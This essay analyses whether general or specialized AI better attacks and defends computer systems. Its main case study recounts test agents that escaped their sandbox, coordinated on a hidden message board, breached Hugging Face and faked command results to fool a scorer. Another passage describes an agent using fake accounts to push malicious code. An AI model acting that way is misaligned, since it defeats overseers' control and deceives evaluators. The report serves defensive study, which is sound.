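*The Offensive Frontier* (2026), from the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton, also tests models by stage. It divides an attack into seven stages, from scouting the target to taking control of its network, and reports that a leading model can complete the full sequence alone against a real network. It argues that tests of a model by itself understate the risk, which also depends on the tools and software around the model. Booz Allen has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it published the results alongside a product for disrupting such attacks, as The Next Web's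 *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking* points out. Nobody has independently verified the firm's claim that countermeasures cut attackers' success by more than 95%.

Even the strongest models often fail against real products. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests on current, off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra succeeded at 63% of the easy tasks, up from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and at 30% of the medium ones, up from 15%. An attack that required completing several medium tasks would rarely work unless the attacker could retry the failed tasks or find a way around them.

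Attackers may not need a serious flaw. Siddharth Deshpande of Palo Alto Networks told The Straits Times that AI agents can combine several minor bugs into a major attack. Organizations tend to fix serious flaws first, so the minor ones may stay open for longer. The breadth argument applies here on a small scale, within one domain, because each bug looks unimportant by itself. A tool that checks how bugs in the same network could combine would defend better than one that ranks each bug separately, but it could still be a narrow tool.

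It also matters whether AI gives advice or acts. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* tested whether people could carry out three attacks from start to finish with help from models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. The help mostly made no statistically significant difference. The completion rate for the easiest attack was 18 percentage points higher among novices with AI than among novices without it, but almost nobody completed the harder ones, with or without AI.

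Less than a year later, a second RAND study compared human hackers with AI agents. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) found that the AI available in April 2026 made hacking much more widely accessible than 2025 models had, even to people without special expertise. A novice's lack of skill matters less with an agent than with an adviser, because the agent can carry out the steps itself and the novice doesn't have to understand each one well enough to do it.

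### A laboratory trial with novices

An AI agent can run commands on a computer, but it can't physically do laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested how much AI helps novices do that work. They recruited 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI, and 77 to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that developers use to block dangerous requests.

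The participants worked alone on five tasks that represented the steps for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Hong and colleagues used a harmless laboratory virus and gave no instructions beyond the goal of each task. Their main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) did so, a difference far from statistically significant.

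The results for separate tasks were a little more favorable to AI. For example, 68.8% of people with AI succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% of those without it. In a later analysis of all the tasks together, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also got further through the procedures on average, even when they didn't finish.

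If the tasks were independent, a 1.4-fold gain on each of the three would compound to about 2.7-fold. The estimated gain for completing all three was only 1.3-fold, with a range from 0.69 to 2.35. One reason is that the AI's help was uneven, and help with most steps doesn't improve the overall result much if the AI fails at one of the hardest. The models gave useful instructions for growing cells, but they often gave participants the wrong sequences and materials for assembling DNA.

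Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. A video can show how healthy cells look or how to keep a sample clean, both of which are harder to learn from text. So even an attack that stays within biology can require several quite different skills, and the AI mainly supplied knowledge.

The trial doesn't rule out a larger danger. Only nine of the 153 participants completed all three central tasks, five of them without AI, so the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing them. The participants' work was also easier than an attacker's in some ways, since they had a fully equipped laboratory, didn't need to buy materials secretly, and never had to combine the tasks into one project. The trial also measured average novices, whereas an attacker might be unusually capable or determined.

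Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that people rely too much on tacit knowledge, meaning skills that come from practice and are hard to write down, as a barrier to attacks. Their example is a Norwegian extremist who managed the complicated chemistry needed to make an explosive. They worry that safety assessments that count on this barrier may create a false sense of security. The extremist's success is a good reason not to judge the most determined attackers by the average student, though it doesn't show that novices can make viruses.

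The trial's result may also become outdated, as RAND's first result on hacking did. Hong and colleagues warn against using the trial to estimate the worst that the latest AI could do, particularly with tools that automate laboratory work. If a machine did the pipetting, an attacker would need less manual skill. Someone could then add a safeguard at the automated laboratory, as Sentinel Bio hopes to do.

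### From one domain into another

Nearly all of these results concern chains within one domain. AISI's industrial range comes closer to spanning two, because the attacker has to get through ordinary computers to reach the system that runs machinery. The first version of Mythos Preview got stuck on the ordinary computers, so the test showed little about its skill with machinery.

Frenos, a security company, asked ten models to plan attacks on simulated water and power systems. Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* reports that the three best commercial models produced workable plans in 89.5% to 92.9% of attempts, while the best open-weight model did so in 36.2%. But Frenos gave the models the information they needed, and nobody carried out the plans. Some plans left out critical steps or relied on access that the attacker wouldn't have had, and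 one such gap can make a whole plan fail.

In January 2026, hackers used Anthropic's Claude to attack a water utility in Mexico. They identified the interfaces for monitoring its equipment but failed to break into the controls. This fits the idea that separating office computers from machinery can stop an attacker who has already got past the first defenses, though one failed attack isn't strong evidence.

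Hacking and persuasion are easier to combine, because an AI can do both through a computer. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic models went on a hacking spree* reports that in July 2026, during an AISI test, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and used fake accounts to win approval for it, until a human reviewer refused. The fake accounts could only help the agent win approval, so a person who examined the code could stop the attack without recognizing that the accounts were fake.

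### Killing everyone or defeating every defense

In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), RAND examined three ways AI might contribute to human extinction: starting a nuclear war, creating and releasing pathogens, and deliberately disrupting the climate. ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist* reports that the researchers found extinction possible but extremely difficult to bring about, and pandemics a greater threat than nuclear war or climate change. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that he worries more about pandemics and nuclear war themselves than about AI doom.

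According to The Sociable, RAND concluded that AI was unlikely to wipe out humanity on its own, but could cause considerable devastation if someone programmed it to do so and it had enough access to critical systems and the power to make decisions. These three conditions involve much more than technical skill in a single domain, but people could meet them all without the AI having to hack or persuade anyone. For example, a government that connected an AI to its weapons and let it decide when to use them would remove some of the hardest steps in an attack. Governments can defend against this without AI by refusing to give it that control.

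Causing human extinction is also much harder than causing a catastrophe. A pathogen that killed 1% of humanity would kill about 80 million people, and its maker wouldn't have to find survivors in remote places or overcome every country's defenses. An attacker who would need skills from many domains to kill everyone might therefore need skills from far fewer to do terrible damage. So RAND's conclusion doesn't contradict otto.barten and Martin's fear that one deadly biological weapon could be enough for an AI to seize power.

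Vitalik Buterin considers how an attack in other domains could undermine a biological defense. The filters, tests and other measures he proposes depend on three conditions: the AI doesn't control all local security forces, doesn't hack everyone's defenses, and doesn't talk people out of defending themselves. If each condition had an independent 90% chance of holding, all three would hold only 73% of the time (0.9³). Here the attacker doesn't need to succeed in all of these domains, because breaking one condition may be enough.

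The defender still doesn't need one general system to protect all three. Buterin thinks better software and hardware could protect the second condition, while a less centralized supply of information, together with AI that helps people spot manipulation, could protect the third. He is less sure about the first, because some countries run their police locally and others have strong national commands. He wants governments to use a mix of locally developed and open-source technology for physical security, but fears they will all take the easy option and depend on one company. An attacker who took over that company's software might break the first two conditions with one hack.

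## Whether attackers get in through gaps between specialized tools

According to the third premise of the breadth argument, narrow tools leave gaps between them, and an attack that combines several skills can get through those gaps. The imaginary cloned-voice attack did this. Real attacks are less clear-cut, because the same attacker often uses both a gap between two tools and a flaw inside one of them.

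### Four kinds of seam

These gaps, or seams, come in at least four kinds.

An *unwatched asset* is a device, program or account that no tool monitors. In a 2025 case from the security firm S-RM, a company's protective software stopped a ransomware gang on one machine, so the gang attacked from a networked camera that had no such software. Many firewalls and other network devices can't run the monitoring programs that companies install on laptops, so they can go unwatched too.

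*Lost context* occurs when one tool or team passes on a conclusion without the evidence behind it. In the cloned-voice case, the payment system received a valid login but no record that a clerk had just reset the password after a phone call.

With *borrowed trust*, one system accepts whatever another has approved. Many companies do this on purpose with single sign-on, which lets one login open many programs. An attacker who deceives the login system gets into all of them.

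An *unowned alert* is a warning that nobody has both the duty and the authority to act on. A more capable detector wouldn't fix this, because the existing tool has already detected the attack.

John Lambert of Microsoft made a well-known remark about why defenders overlook seams, saying that defenders think in lists while attackers think in graphs. Suppose a company lists its computers by importance, with the payroll server at the top and an old print server at the bottom. The print server holds a saved administrator password that also opens the payroll server. The list gives the print server low priority, but a graph of which machines give access to which would show that an attacker who gets into it is one step from the payroll server.

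Once the graph exists, a short program can find the shortest route to the payroll server from each of 10,000 computers. Drawing the graph is the hard part, because there may be no record that the administrator's password was on the print server. Lambert's remark is therefore a good argument for mapping how systems connect, which is a narrow job.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The closest thing to a test of a general attacker against ordinary defenses happened by accident in July 2026. Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model trained to be very persistent. It used ExploitGym, a test in which each agent has to exploit a flaw in a program. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards it applies to its public products so that it could measure the models' full ability. It intended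 the agents to have no contact with the internet or with each other.

According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and some may be impossible. Agents given these tasks began looking for ways to cheat. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed among themselves.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the best account of what the agents did. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack.

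Hugging Face's security team concluded that the agents were trying to steal the test's answers. METR, which could read the agents' reasoning, thinks they were mainly trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's technical timeline, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. The agents ran their own commands on 41 of the workers (processing units) that handle users' datasets, and they downloaded four private collections of the company's code. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling one worker to having administrator access in several clusters of machines.

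The damage was small by comparison. The only customer content they accessed was five datasets, which seem to have contained material for ExploitGym and a similar test. Hugging Face found no tampering with public models and datasets.

The attacker was a group of agents rather than a single one that could see everything. One agent coordinated much of the early work and, while active, sent roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Of 30 agents METR picked at random, nine had at some point received work traceable to this coordinator. The agents developed signals for claiming work or telling others to stop, but they still duplicated effort and sometimes came into conflict. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group.

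This arrangement resembles Drexler's services in having a dispatcher and a shared record, although every agent was a general model. The agents could also use the message board to tell all the others immediately when they found something useful, while their opponents had no such board.

### Which boundaries failed

The agents crossed boundaries inside OpenAI, inside Hugging Face and between the two companies. The classifications in the right-hand column are approximate because some failures fit more than one description.

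| Boundary | What went wrong | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Between one test agent and another | All of them could use the same internal service for software packages, and they left messages there | Borrowed trust |
| Between the tests and the internet | The package service could reach outside, and it had flaws that nobody knew about | Borrowed trust and flaws in one product |
| Between OpenAI's alerts and its decision to stop the tests | Staff investigated warnings, but the tests continued or soon resumed | Unowned alert and lost context |
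| Between the agents and other organizations' systems | The agents used a third party's test application, which required no login, as a base | Unwatched asset |
| Between the public and Hugging Face's accounts | Users had exposed working credentials on the internet | Borrowed trust |
| Between users' datasets and Hugging Face's machines | The software that processes datasets had flaws | Flaws in one product |
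| Between Hugging Face's clusters | One shared credential had administrator rights in several of them | Borrowed trust |
| Between Hugging Face's alerts and its staff | Several tools raised signals, but these were slow to come together | Lost context |
| Between the two companies | Each began by investigating its own part of the attack | Lost context |

Most of the rows describe seams, but seams didn't necessarily cause most of the harm. The agents needed flaws inside individual products to leave the test environment and to run commands at Hugging Face. If either product had lacked those flaws, the agents would have had to find another route. Seams had more effect on how far the agents got afterwards and how long it took anyone to understand what was happening.

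OpenAI describes the systems its agents attacked as hardened, but noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary on a technology company's website, emphasizes ordinary mistakes. The worst was a setup error that gave the shared credential excessive rights. In two other cases, a program the agents had taken over could read keys it should never have had. The timeline itself concludes that "machine-speed offense makes ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders." The attack is therefore weaker evidence about what general attackers can do to a company that has already fixed such mistakes.

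### Warnings that did not stop the tests

OpenAI's staff and monitoring tools detected suspicious agent activity before the attack. Around 26 May, an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym test and found that agents were passing messages through the package service, but the people on call advised that the test didn't need to stop.

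The agents kept the service so busy that it failed on 4 July. The next day, staff discovered that someone had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and replaced it with a rebuilt version. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, and just after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents reached the internet again.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure both to notice warnings and to act on them. Staff had found the message board by 27 June, but OpenAI writes that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand its significance. They dealt with a broken service without connecting it to a group of agents that were learning to cooperate.

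The warnings were probably also hard to interpret, because an agent in a hacking test is supposed to behave like a hacker. People who dismiss one warning as normal test activity are likely to dismiss the next for the same reason, so three warnings may protect little better than one.

### What detected the attack and what ended it

AI helped detect the attack on Hugging Face. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it uses a language model to sort through security signals, and connecting several of these signals revealed the intrusion. According to noze's summary of the later timeline, however, nothing combined the signals from several tools, including the central logging system, or ranked them highly enough while the attack was under way.

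Both accounts can be true if the connection came late. The agents first ran their own commands on Hugging Face's machines on the afternoon of Saturday 11 July, and the last action the company recovered came about 46 hours later, on Monday. Anyone who first looked at the alerts at 09:00 UTC on Monday would have been almost 41 hours behind the agents, which had spread across several clusters in under 13 hours. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a severe one reaches a member of staff within minutes on any day of the week, which improves staffing and routing more than detection.

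Early on 12 July, many of the agents' runs finished at once, for reasons METR could not determine. All the main coordinators METR had identified were gone by that morning, and activity against Hugging Face dropped. On 13 July, Hugging Face ended the attack by cutting off the remaining agents' access. To recover, it fixed the flaws, replaced credentials and rebuilt the affected machines. None of these steps requires a general AI, but the defenders were also lucky that so many agents stopped by themselves, since a criminal would have kept them running.

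Finding out whose agents they were took longer. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI, a customer, got in touch the next day because it was worried about its own data. On 19 July, an alert led OpenAI's staff to agents that had gained high-level access to OpenAI's research systems. While investigating, they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on another company's service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, which suggested that both companies were investigating the same attack. By then it was 20 July, 12 days after the agents had got back onto the internet.

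A single general agent at either company would have had the same difficulty, because it would have lacked the other company's records. The companies solved the problem by comparing what they knew, and a standing agreement to exchange lists of stolen credentials might have let them do so sooner.

AI was more useful for working out what had happened. Hugging Face used language models to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events, and it estimates that they did in hours what would usually take days. It first tried models hosted by other companies, but their safeguards blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run on its own computers.

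This was a general model in a narrow role. It had to understand many kinds of technical evidence and adapt to unfamiliar data, but it didn't have to decide what to shut down. It also needed no knowledge outside computing, because the whole attack took place in software.

These accounts have limits. Hugging Face was the victim, and OpenAI was responsible for the attacking agents. METR was independent and took no payment, apart from free use of OpenAI's models for its analysis, but OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report. METR's investigation did not cover how well the safeguards worked or how far the intrusion went. Nobody planned the attack as an experiment, so it doesn't show how a different defense would have performed.

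### Would one integrated system do better?

Replacing many separate security tools with one platform should keep context from getting lost between them, but this may not be enough. When Hugging Face was attacked, it already had a system that collected logs from several sources. It also needed something to recognize that the evidence was important and a person to receive the warning in time.

Integration can also let an attacker use one stolen credential to enter several systems. Suppose a company has five clusters with separate credentials, and an attacker has an independent 10% chance of stealing each one. The attacker gets into at least one cluster 41% of the time, but into all five only once in 100,000 attempts. If one shared credential opens all five and is just as hard to steal, the attacker gets in only 10% of the time, but always reaches all five clusters. A company that could survive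 the loss of one cluster might reasonably prefer separate credentials.

OpenAI concludes that each security goal needs several overlapping controls that don't depend on each other. Such controls can still share information by logging what they detect in the same record, as long as each can block an action by itself and neither can switch the other off.

Breach statistics rarely show what share of breaches comes from gaps between tools rather than failures inside one tool, because they usually sort incidents by how the attacker first got in. They would count the attack on Hugging Face as a case of exposed credentials or flawed software, and leave out the gaps that allowed it to spread. A simple comparison of companies with integrated tools and companies with separate ones would also be hard to interpret, because a company that can afford to replace all its tools may also have more security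 staff.

### How far ordinary measures go

Each kind of gap between tools has a fairly ordinary remedy. An inventory of devices and accounts reveals which ones are unmonitored. A shared record preserves context between tools, and narrower permissions limit how far an attacker can exploit one system's trust in another. If no one is responsible for an alert, a company can name someone to respond and give that person the authority to stop suspicious activity.

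OpenAI's repairs are mostly of this type. It has restricted network access from its research systems, with two separate layers of isolation for risky work. It now calls in staff at any hour for the most severe alerts. If staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also defining who may stop a test, and building tools that can stop all tests of a given type at once. Under the 30-minute rule, the warning of 27 June would probably have led to a pause, because it wasn't a false alarm.

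These measures are hard to maintain. OpenAI points out that systems change quickly and that several unrelated changes, made over days or weeks, can together open a gap. Suppose a company adds 20 devices a week and updates its inventory every 13 weeks. By the time of each update, 260 devices are missing from the list, and an attacker may need only one. With a daily automatic scan, more than a handful would rarely be missing. The scan is a narrow tool, but somebody has to notice if it skips part of the network.

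A shared record also has to be accurate. METR found clear evidence in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts that agents had faked the results of some of their commands to deceive the automatic scorer, though only in small tests. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its monitors ultimately use, which is hard to reconcile with the altered results in the transcripts METR received. Either way, a record kept where the attacker can't reach it is more reliable than one that depends on reports from a machine the attacker controls.

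One of OpenAI's improvements does rely on general AI. The company has expanded a system in which models read its agents' written reasoning and look for signs of cheating or unauthorized access. OpenAI says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, since the agents often discussed their plans openly, but OpenAI made this judgment after it knew what to look for. Hugging Face could not have used this method because victims don't normally have access to an attacker's reasoning.

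### The seams that would remain

An inventory would have listed OpenAI's package service, but not the possibility that agents would turn it into a message board, because nobody had designed it for that. Even with a complete list of assets, defenders have to adapt when attackers find a new use for a familiar one. A strict rule can sometimes help even if nobody foresaw the new use. The agents could not have created that message board if each had been able to use only its own separate copy of the service.

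Ambiguous evidence is harder to handle with rules. Someone has to judge whether an agent in a hacking test is doing its task or escaping from it, and whether a strange message is harmless or the start of something dangerous. A person can do this if there are few alerts, but an AI model may have to help if there are thousands. Neither needs the authority to do more than order a pause.

The breadth argument is strongest for gaps between domains. A hospital, a bank and a telephone company keep records in different formats, and a program can combine them only if somebody foresaw the connection. A system with broad knowledge might recognize a connection nobody foresaw. It would still need access to the records, just as a DNA company can't recognize an order split among several sellers without the other sellers' records. Confidentiality, competition and the law often keep such records apart, so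 closing these gaps may depend more on agreements between organizations than on the kind of AI each one uses.

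## Whether general models defend better than specialized ones

The best evidence on how much generality helps defense comes from software, because people can plant flaws in a program and count how many a system finds. Defending software involves at least four jobs: finding flaws, repairing them, detecting intruders, and investigating and responding to attacks. A general model could be far better than a specialized tool at one job and no better at another.

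A specialized tool may be a conventional program built for one job, or a language model with extra training in one field. A language model that is small, meaning it has fewer parameters than the leading models, may still be general if it has learned about every subject.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the agency behind the helicopter tests, ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025, in which teams built systems to find and repair software flaws without human help. Seven of the 42 teams reached the final, which lasted about 143 hours in August 2025. According to *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), the final used real open-source programs written in C and Java. These contained 63 flaws, most of which the organizers had written themselves so that no language model could have seen them in training.

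According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the seven systems together found 54 of the flaws (86%) and repaired 43 (68%). In the semifinal a year earlier, teams had found 37%.

DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task. Its *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* defines this as the cost of one success, which could be proving that a flaw exists, repairing it, judging a report about it, or linking these results together. The teams spent about $359,000 in total, including $82,000 on language models. That is roughly $8,300 for each of the 43 flaws they repaired. The figure is this high partly because seven teams were working on the same flaws.

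All seven systems combined language models with conventional tools. The main conventional tool was a fuzzer, a very narrow program that feeds another program huge numbers of altered inputs and checks for crashes. Zhang and colleagues ran a fuzzer alone on the same programs, and it found 34 of the 63 flaws. It found 30 of the 40 in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java. They started it at the right entry point for each flaw, so it had less to search than the seven systems did.

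The finalists found 22 flaws that the fuzzer had missed. Some appear only when the input is a valid PDF containing a certain kind of form, or text that the program first has to decode. Random changes almost never produce such an input. A language model can read the code, work out the format and write a short script that creates one. Zhang and colleagues credit language models with most of this gain, since even systems that added little besides a language model to basic fuzzing found several of these flaws.

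Broad training seems to have helped here, because one model supplied knowledge of document formats, web addresses and compression. But 15 of the 22 flaws were in tasks that gave the system a recent code change, which indicated roughly where to look. The models also failed on some flaws that appear only after several steps of encryption, because their small errors accumulated.

The final ranking is weak evidence of how good the models were. Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points, and Trail of Bits came second with 219.4. Zhang and colleagues, some of whom work at Georgia Tech, which was part of the winning team, attribute most of the score differences to reliability. One program needed about a terabyte of disk space during testing, which probably helped disable two of the other systems. The researchers estimate that a system that reliably applied standard techniques would have finished in the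 top three.

Trail of Bits avoided the most advanced reasoning models because it believed cheaper ones would be enough if it divided the problem well. Theori, which came third, relied mostly on language models and told Infosecurity Magazine that its system would still work without the other parts.

The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 of these, including 11 with repairs, and Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, including 12 with repairs. In a follow-up program that ended in March 2026, the finalists found 83 flaws in real software, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

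### How well a general coding agent repairs flaws

Zhang and colleagues also tested Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, on repairs alone. For each flaw, they gave it an input that triggered the flaw and the resulting crash report. It correctly repaired 33 of the 63 flaws. A minimal agent, which could only search the code and write repairs, repaired 31, so the extra software in Claude Code added little. Because both agents used general Claude models, the comparison doesn't measure the effect of general training.

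Claude Code's repairs for 53 flaws passed every automatic check, but experts rejected the repairs for 20 of those flaws. One repair stopped an image program from crashing but gave the edges of some pictures the wrong colors. Others put an arbitrary limit on an endless loop without correcting its cause.

About 16% and 21% of the two best finalists' submitted repairs were wrong, compared with 38% for Claude Code. The comparison isn't exact, because the finalists could choose which repairs to submit. The more accurate systems tended to check their repairs, mostly with narrow methods, by testing them against several inputs, running a fuzzer on the repaired program, or having a language model criticize them.

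The finalists and the two agents all failed to repair the same seven Java flaws. One was a text-matching pattern that takes an extremely long time to run on certain inputs. Zhang and colleagues suggest giving the model a conventional program that analyzes such patterns, because models can't reliably work out the worst case. This narrow tool would fill a gap in the general model's abilities.

### Defensive programs at the AI companies

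In April 2026, through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave a limited group of companies access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could find and repair flaws in important software. It promised up to $100 million in free use of the model. Anthropic says Mythos Preview found thousands of unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Outsiders could check very little of this, because Anthropic said it couldn't publish the details while more than 99% of the flaws were still unrepaired.

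OpenAI has its own program, Daybreak. Schneier on Security mentions Google's August 2025 announcement that its Big Sleep system had found dozens of new flaws in open-source projects. This is also a company's claim about its own product.

Reports from users of Mythos Preview vary. A penetration tester's essay, *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, notes that the makers of the Firefox browser fixed 423 security flaws in April 2026 and credited Mythos with 271. But in curl, a data transfer program that people had already examined very thoroughly, Mythos found only one minor flaw. In a comment on the essay, Stanislav Fort, the founder of the security company AISLE, says his company's system then found six flaws in curl that Mythos had missed. AISLE also reports that FreeBSD, an operating system, credited AISLE and Anthropic with three security advisories each in the same release cycle.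 AISLE sells its system, so it benefits from these comparisons.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examined public evidence and found that the number of serious flaws reported at 21 organizations in May 2026 was 262% above its 2025 level. However, spending on searching for flaws had also risen sharply, and older models might have found many of the same ones with the same budget.

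Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's main advantages in finding flaws are probably fewer false alarms and better judgment about which flaws are serious. This is partly because it is good at writing exploits, programs that use a flaw to do something unauthorized, and a working exploit proves that the flaw is real. This supports the argument of Zhuo and colleagues that defenders need to be able to attack, but the evidence covers only software.

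### Why recognizing a flaw is easier than finding it

AISLE argues that the system around a model matters more than the model itself. To test this in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort isolated the code containing flaws that Anthropic had publicized and showed it to eight small or cheap models. All eight, including one that uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time, recognized a buffer overflow in FreeBSD. Only one fully explained a subtler flaw in OpenBSD, another operating system. The penetration tester points out that Fort's question about OpenBSD told the models which kind of arithmetic to consider, which was a strong hint.

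Choosing which code to examine is a large part of finding flaws. The core of FreeBSD has about 35,000 files. Suppose that ten contain a serious flaw, and that a model flags 90% of those but also 1% of the harmless files. It would report nine real flaws and about 350 false ones, so only one report in 40 would be correct. The same model would look 90% reliable if it were tested only on the ten flawed files.

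A test that uses only flawed code also rewards a model that always reports a flaw. After a reader raised this problem, Fort gave six of the models the repaired version of the FreeBSD code, three times each. All six had found the flaw in every run on the original code, but only one was right in every run on the repaired code, and three reported a flaw every time.

Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) measured how much models' results depend on which code they are given. Semgrep, which sells code scanners, ran five models eight times each. Given the whole file containing the FreeBSD flaw, GPT-5.4 named the right function as its main finding in two runs, and Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro never did. Given only that function, all three identified the flaw in every run.

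Even the file was a tiny part of the operating system. Zhuo and colleagues explain that in a whole project, a model has to understand how data moves through the code, guess which places might be vulnerable, and find an input that meets every condition for reaching them. A flaw may also depend on two pieces of code that look harmless on their own.

Running a search many times can make up for a model that usually misses the flaw. The blog noperator recounts an older test in which OpenAI's o3 found a known flaw in 8 of 100 runs and reported no flaw in 66. At that rate, 28 runs give about a 90% chance of finding the flaw at least once, but someone still has to separate any correct reports from the false ones.

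### A cheap model inside a good scanner

Fort responded to the criticism by building a scanner, described in *System Over Model*, that chooses nothing in advance and goes through every file in the same way. A model first writes a short briefing on the file, including where data from outsiders enters. It then looks for flaws, with examples of common types in its instructions. In several further rounds, the model tries to reject each reported flaw and can search the rest of the code for evidence.

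Fort ran the scanner on the core of FreeBSD with GPT-5.4-nano, OpenAI's cheapest model at the time. Hundreds of reports remained after the final round. He examined the top 30 to 40 with coding assistants and found several real bugs. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed one, and the security team was still investigating another that had been in the code for about 26 years. All the scans and tests cost less than $100 in model fees, not counting the time people spent checking the results.

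Two comparisons suggest that the surrounding software made a large difference.

| Model and task | With a simple question | With Fort's scanner |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 finds the FreeBSD flaw in the whole file | 2 of 8 runs (Semgrep) | 3 of 3 runs |
| GPT-OSS-20B reports no such flaw in the repaired code | 0 of 3 runs (Fort, function only) | 3 of 3 runs |

These are small tests. Semgrep counted only a model's main finding, which may have been stricter than Fort's method, and Fort already knew about the flaw when he built the scanner. The scanner's instructions focus on memory errors in C and C++, so it is a specialized tool made from a general model. Fort says the scanner would probably miss many of the more complicated flaws that AISLE's full system has found.

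Other results also depend on how people use the model. Opus 4.6 missed the OpenBSD flaw in all eight of Semgrep's whole-file runs. According to The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*, the security firm Vidoc then used a workflow that splits the code into chunks, and Opus found the flaw in all three attempts, while GPT-5.4 never did.

A model may also do worse when it has to look for many types of flaw at once. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* tested models on one type of flaw, which lets a website's user open someone else's records. Mythos came 15th out of 17 in the share of known flaws it found, behind an open-weight model that cost $4.29 per run. Mythos was running inside a product configured to look for many types of flaw, which may have lowered its rank, but Semgrep also graded its answers by a different method.

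### Detecting intruders and investigating attacks

A model that is good at finding flaws may not be good at noticing an attack. Of the roughly fifteen sets of security tests that Epoch AI collected, only one, Microsoft's CTI-REALM, focuses explicitly on defense. In it, a model reads reports about attackers' methods and writes rules for detecting those methods in computer logs, and is scored on how well the rules work. A simple program can then apply the rules, so a general model could improve intrusion detection without watching the network itself.

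Defenders also need to judge whether warnings from other tools are real. The AI Cyber Challenge included a small test of this, with 13 warnings about possible flaws, eight of them real. The most accurate system that relied on a language model's judgment got 10 right, and another got nine. A system that called every warning real would have got eight, so the models' judgment added little on this test.

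For investigation, the best result for specialized models comes from IBM. AISLE's *How Specialized AI Systems Beat Frontier Models at Cybersecurity* reports that IBM's CyberPal 2.0 security models, which have 4 to 20 billion parameters, matched or beat leading general models on security tests. One task was to match flaws and bug reports to the right type of weakness, which helps defenders understand the problem. The largest CyberPal model came first and the smallest second. This is good evidence that a specialized model can beat general ones at a well-defined task, but sorting reports into known types doesn't test whether a model could understand a new kind of attack.

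A company can also run a small model on its own computers. During an attack, that can matter more than the model's ability, as Hugging Face found when hosted models blocked its investigation.

### Three explanations for a general model's lead

When a leading general model beats another tool, there are at least three possible reasons. Its broad training may have taught it something useful, such as how a PDF file works. It may simply have more parameters and computing power. Or it may have better software around it, which lets it run programs, try again and check its answers. A company's best product often has all three advantages.

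The existing tests are most informative about the software around the model, because some used the same model in different systems. The evidence on model size is mixed. GPT-OSS-120B fully explained the OpenBSD flaw, while GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller model from the same family, failed. But Qwen3 32B, which uses more parameters at a time than either, classified the flawed code as safe.

The tests provide the least evidence about broad training, because nearly all the models in them are general. CyberPal comes closest to an exception, but it is a specialist made by further training a general model, so it may still depend on what that model had learned.

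A better comparison would start with two models of the same size, trained with the same amount of computing power, one on text about every subject and the other only on text about programming and security. Researchers would then train a larger version of each and test all four models both with a simple question and with a full defensive system. Testing all eight combinations matters because broad training might help only a large model, or only one with good software.

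Every combination would need the same budget, so that no model wins because its owner paid for more attempts. The researchers should use whole programs with newly written flaws, and include repaired programs to count false alarms. If the broad models did better than specialized models of the same size, with the same software and budget, broad training would be the likely reason.

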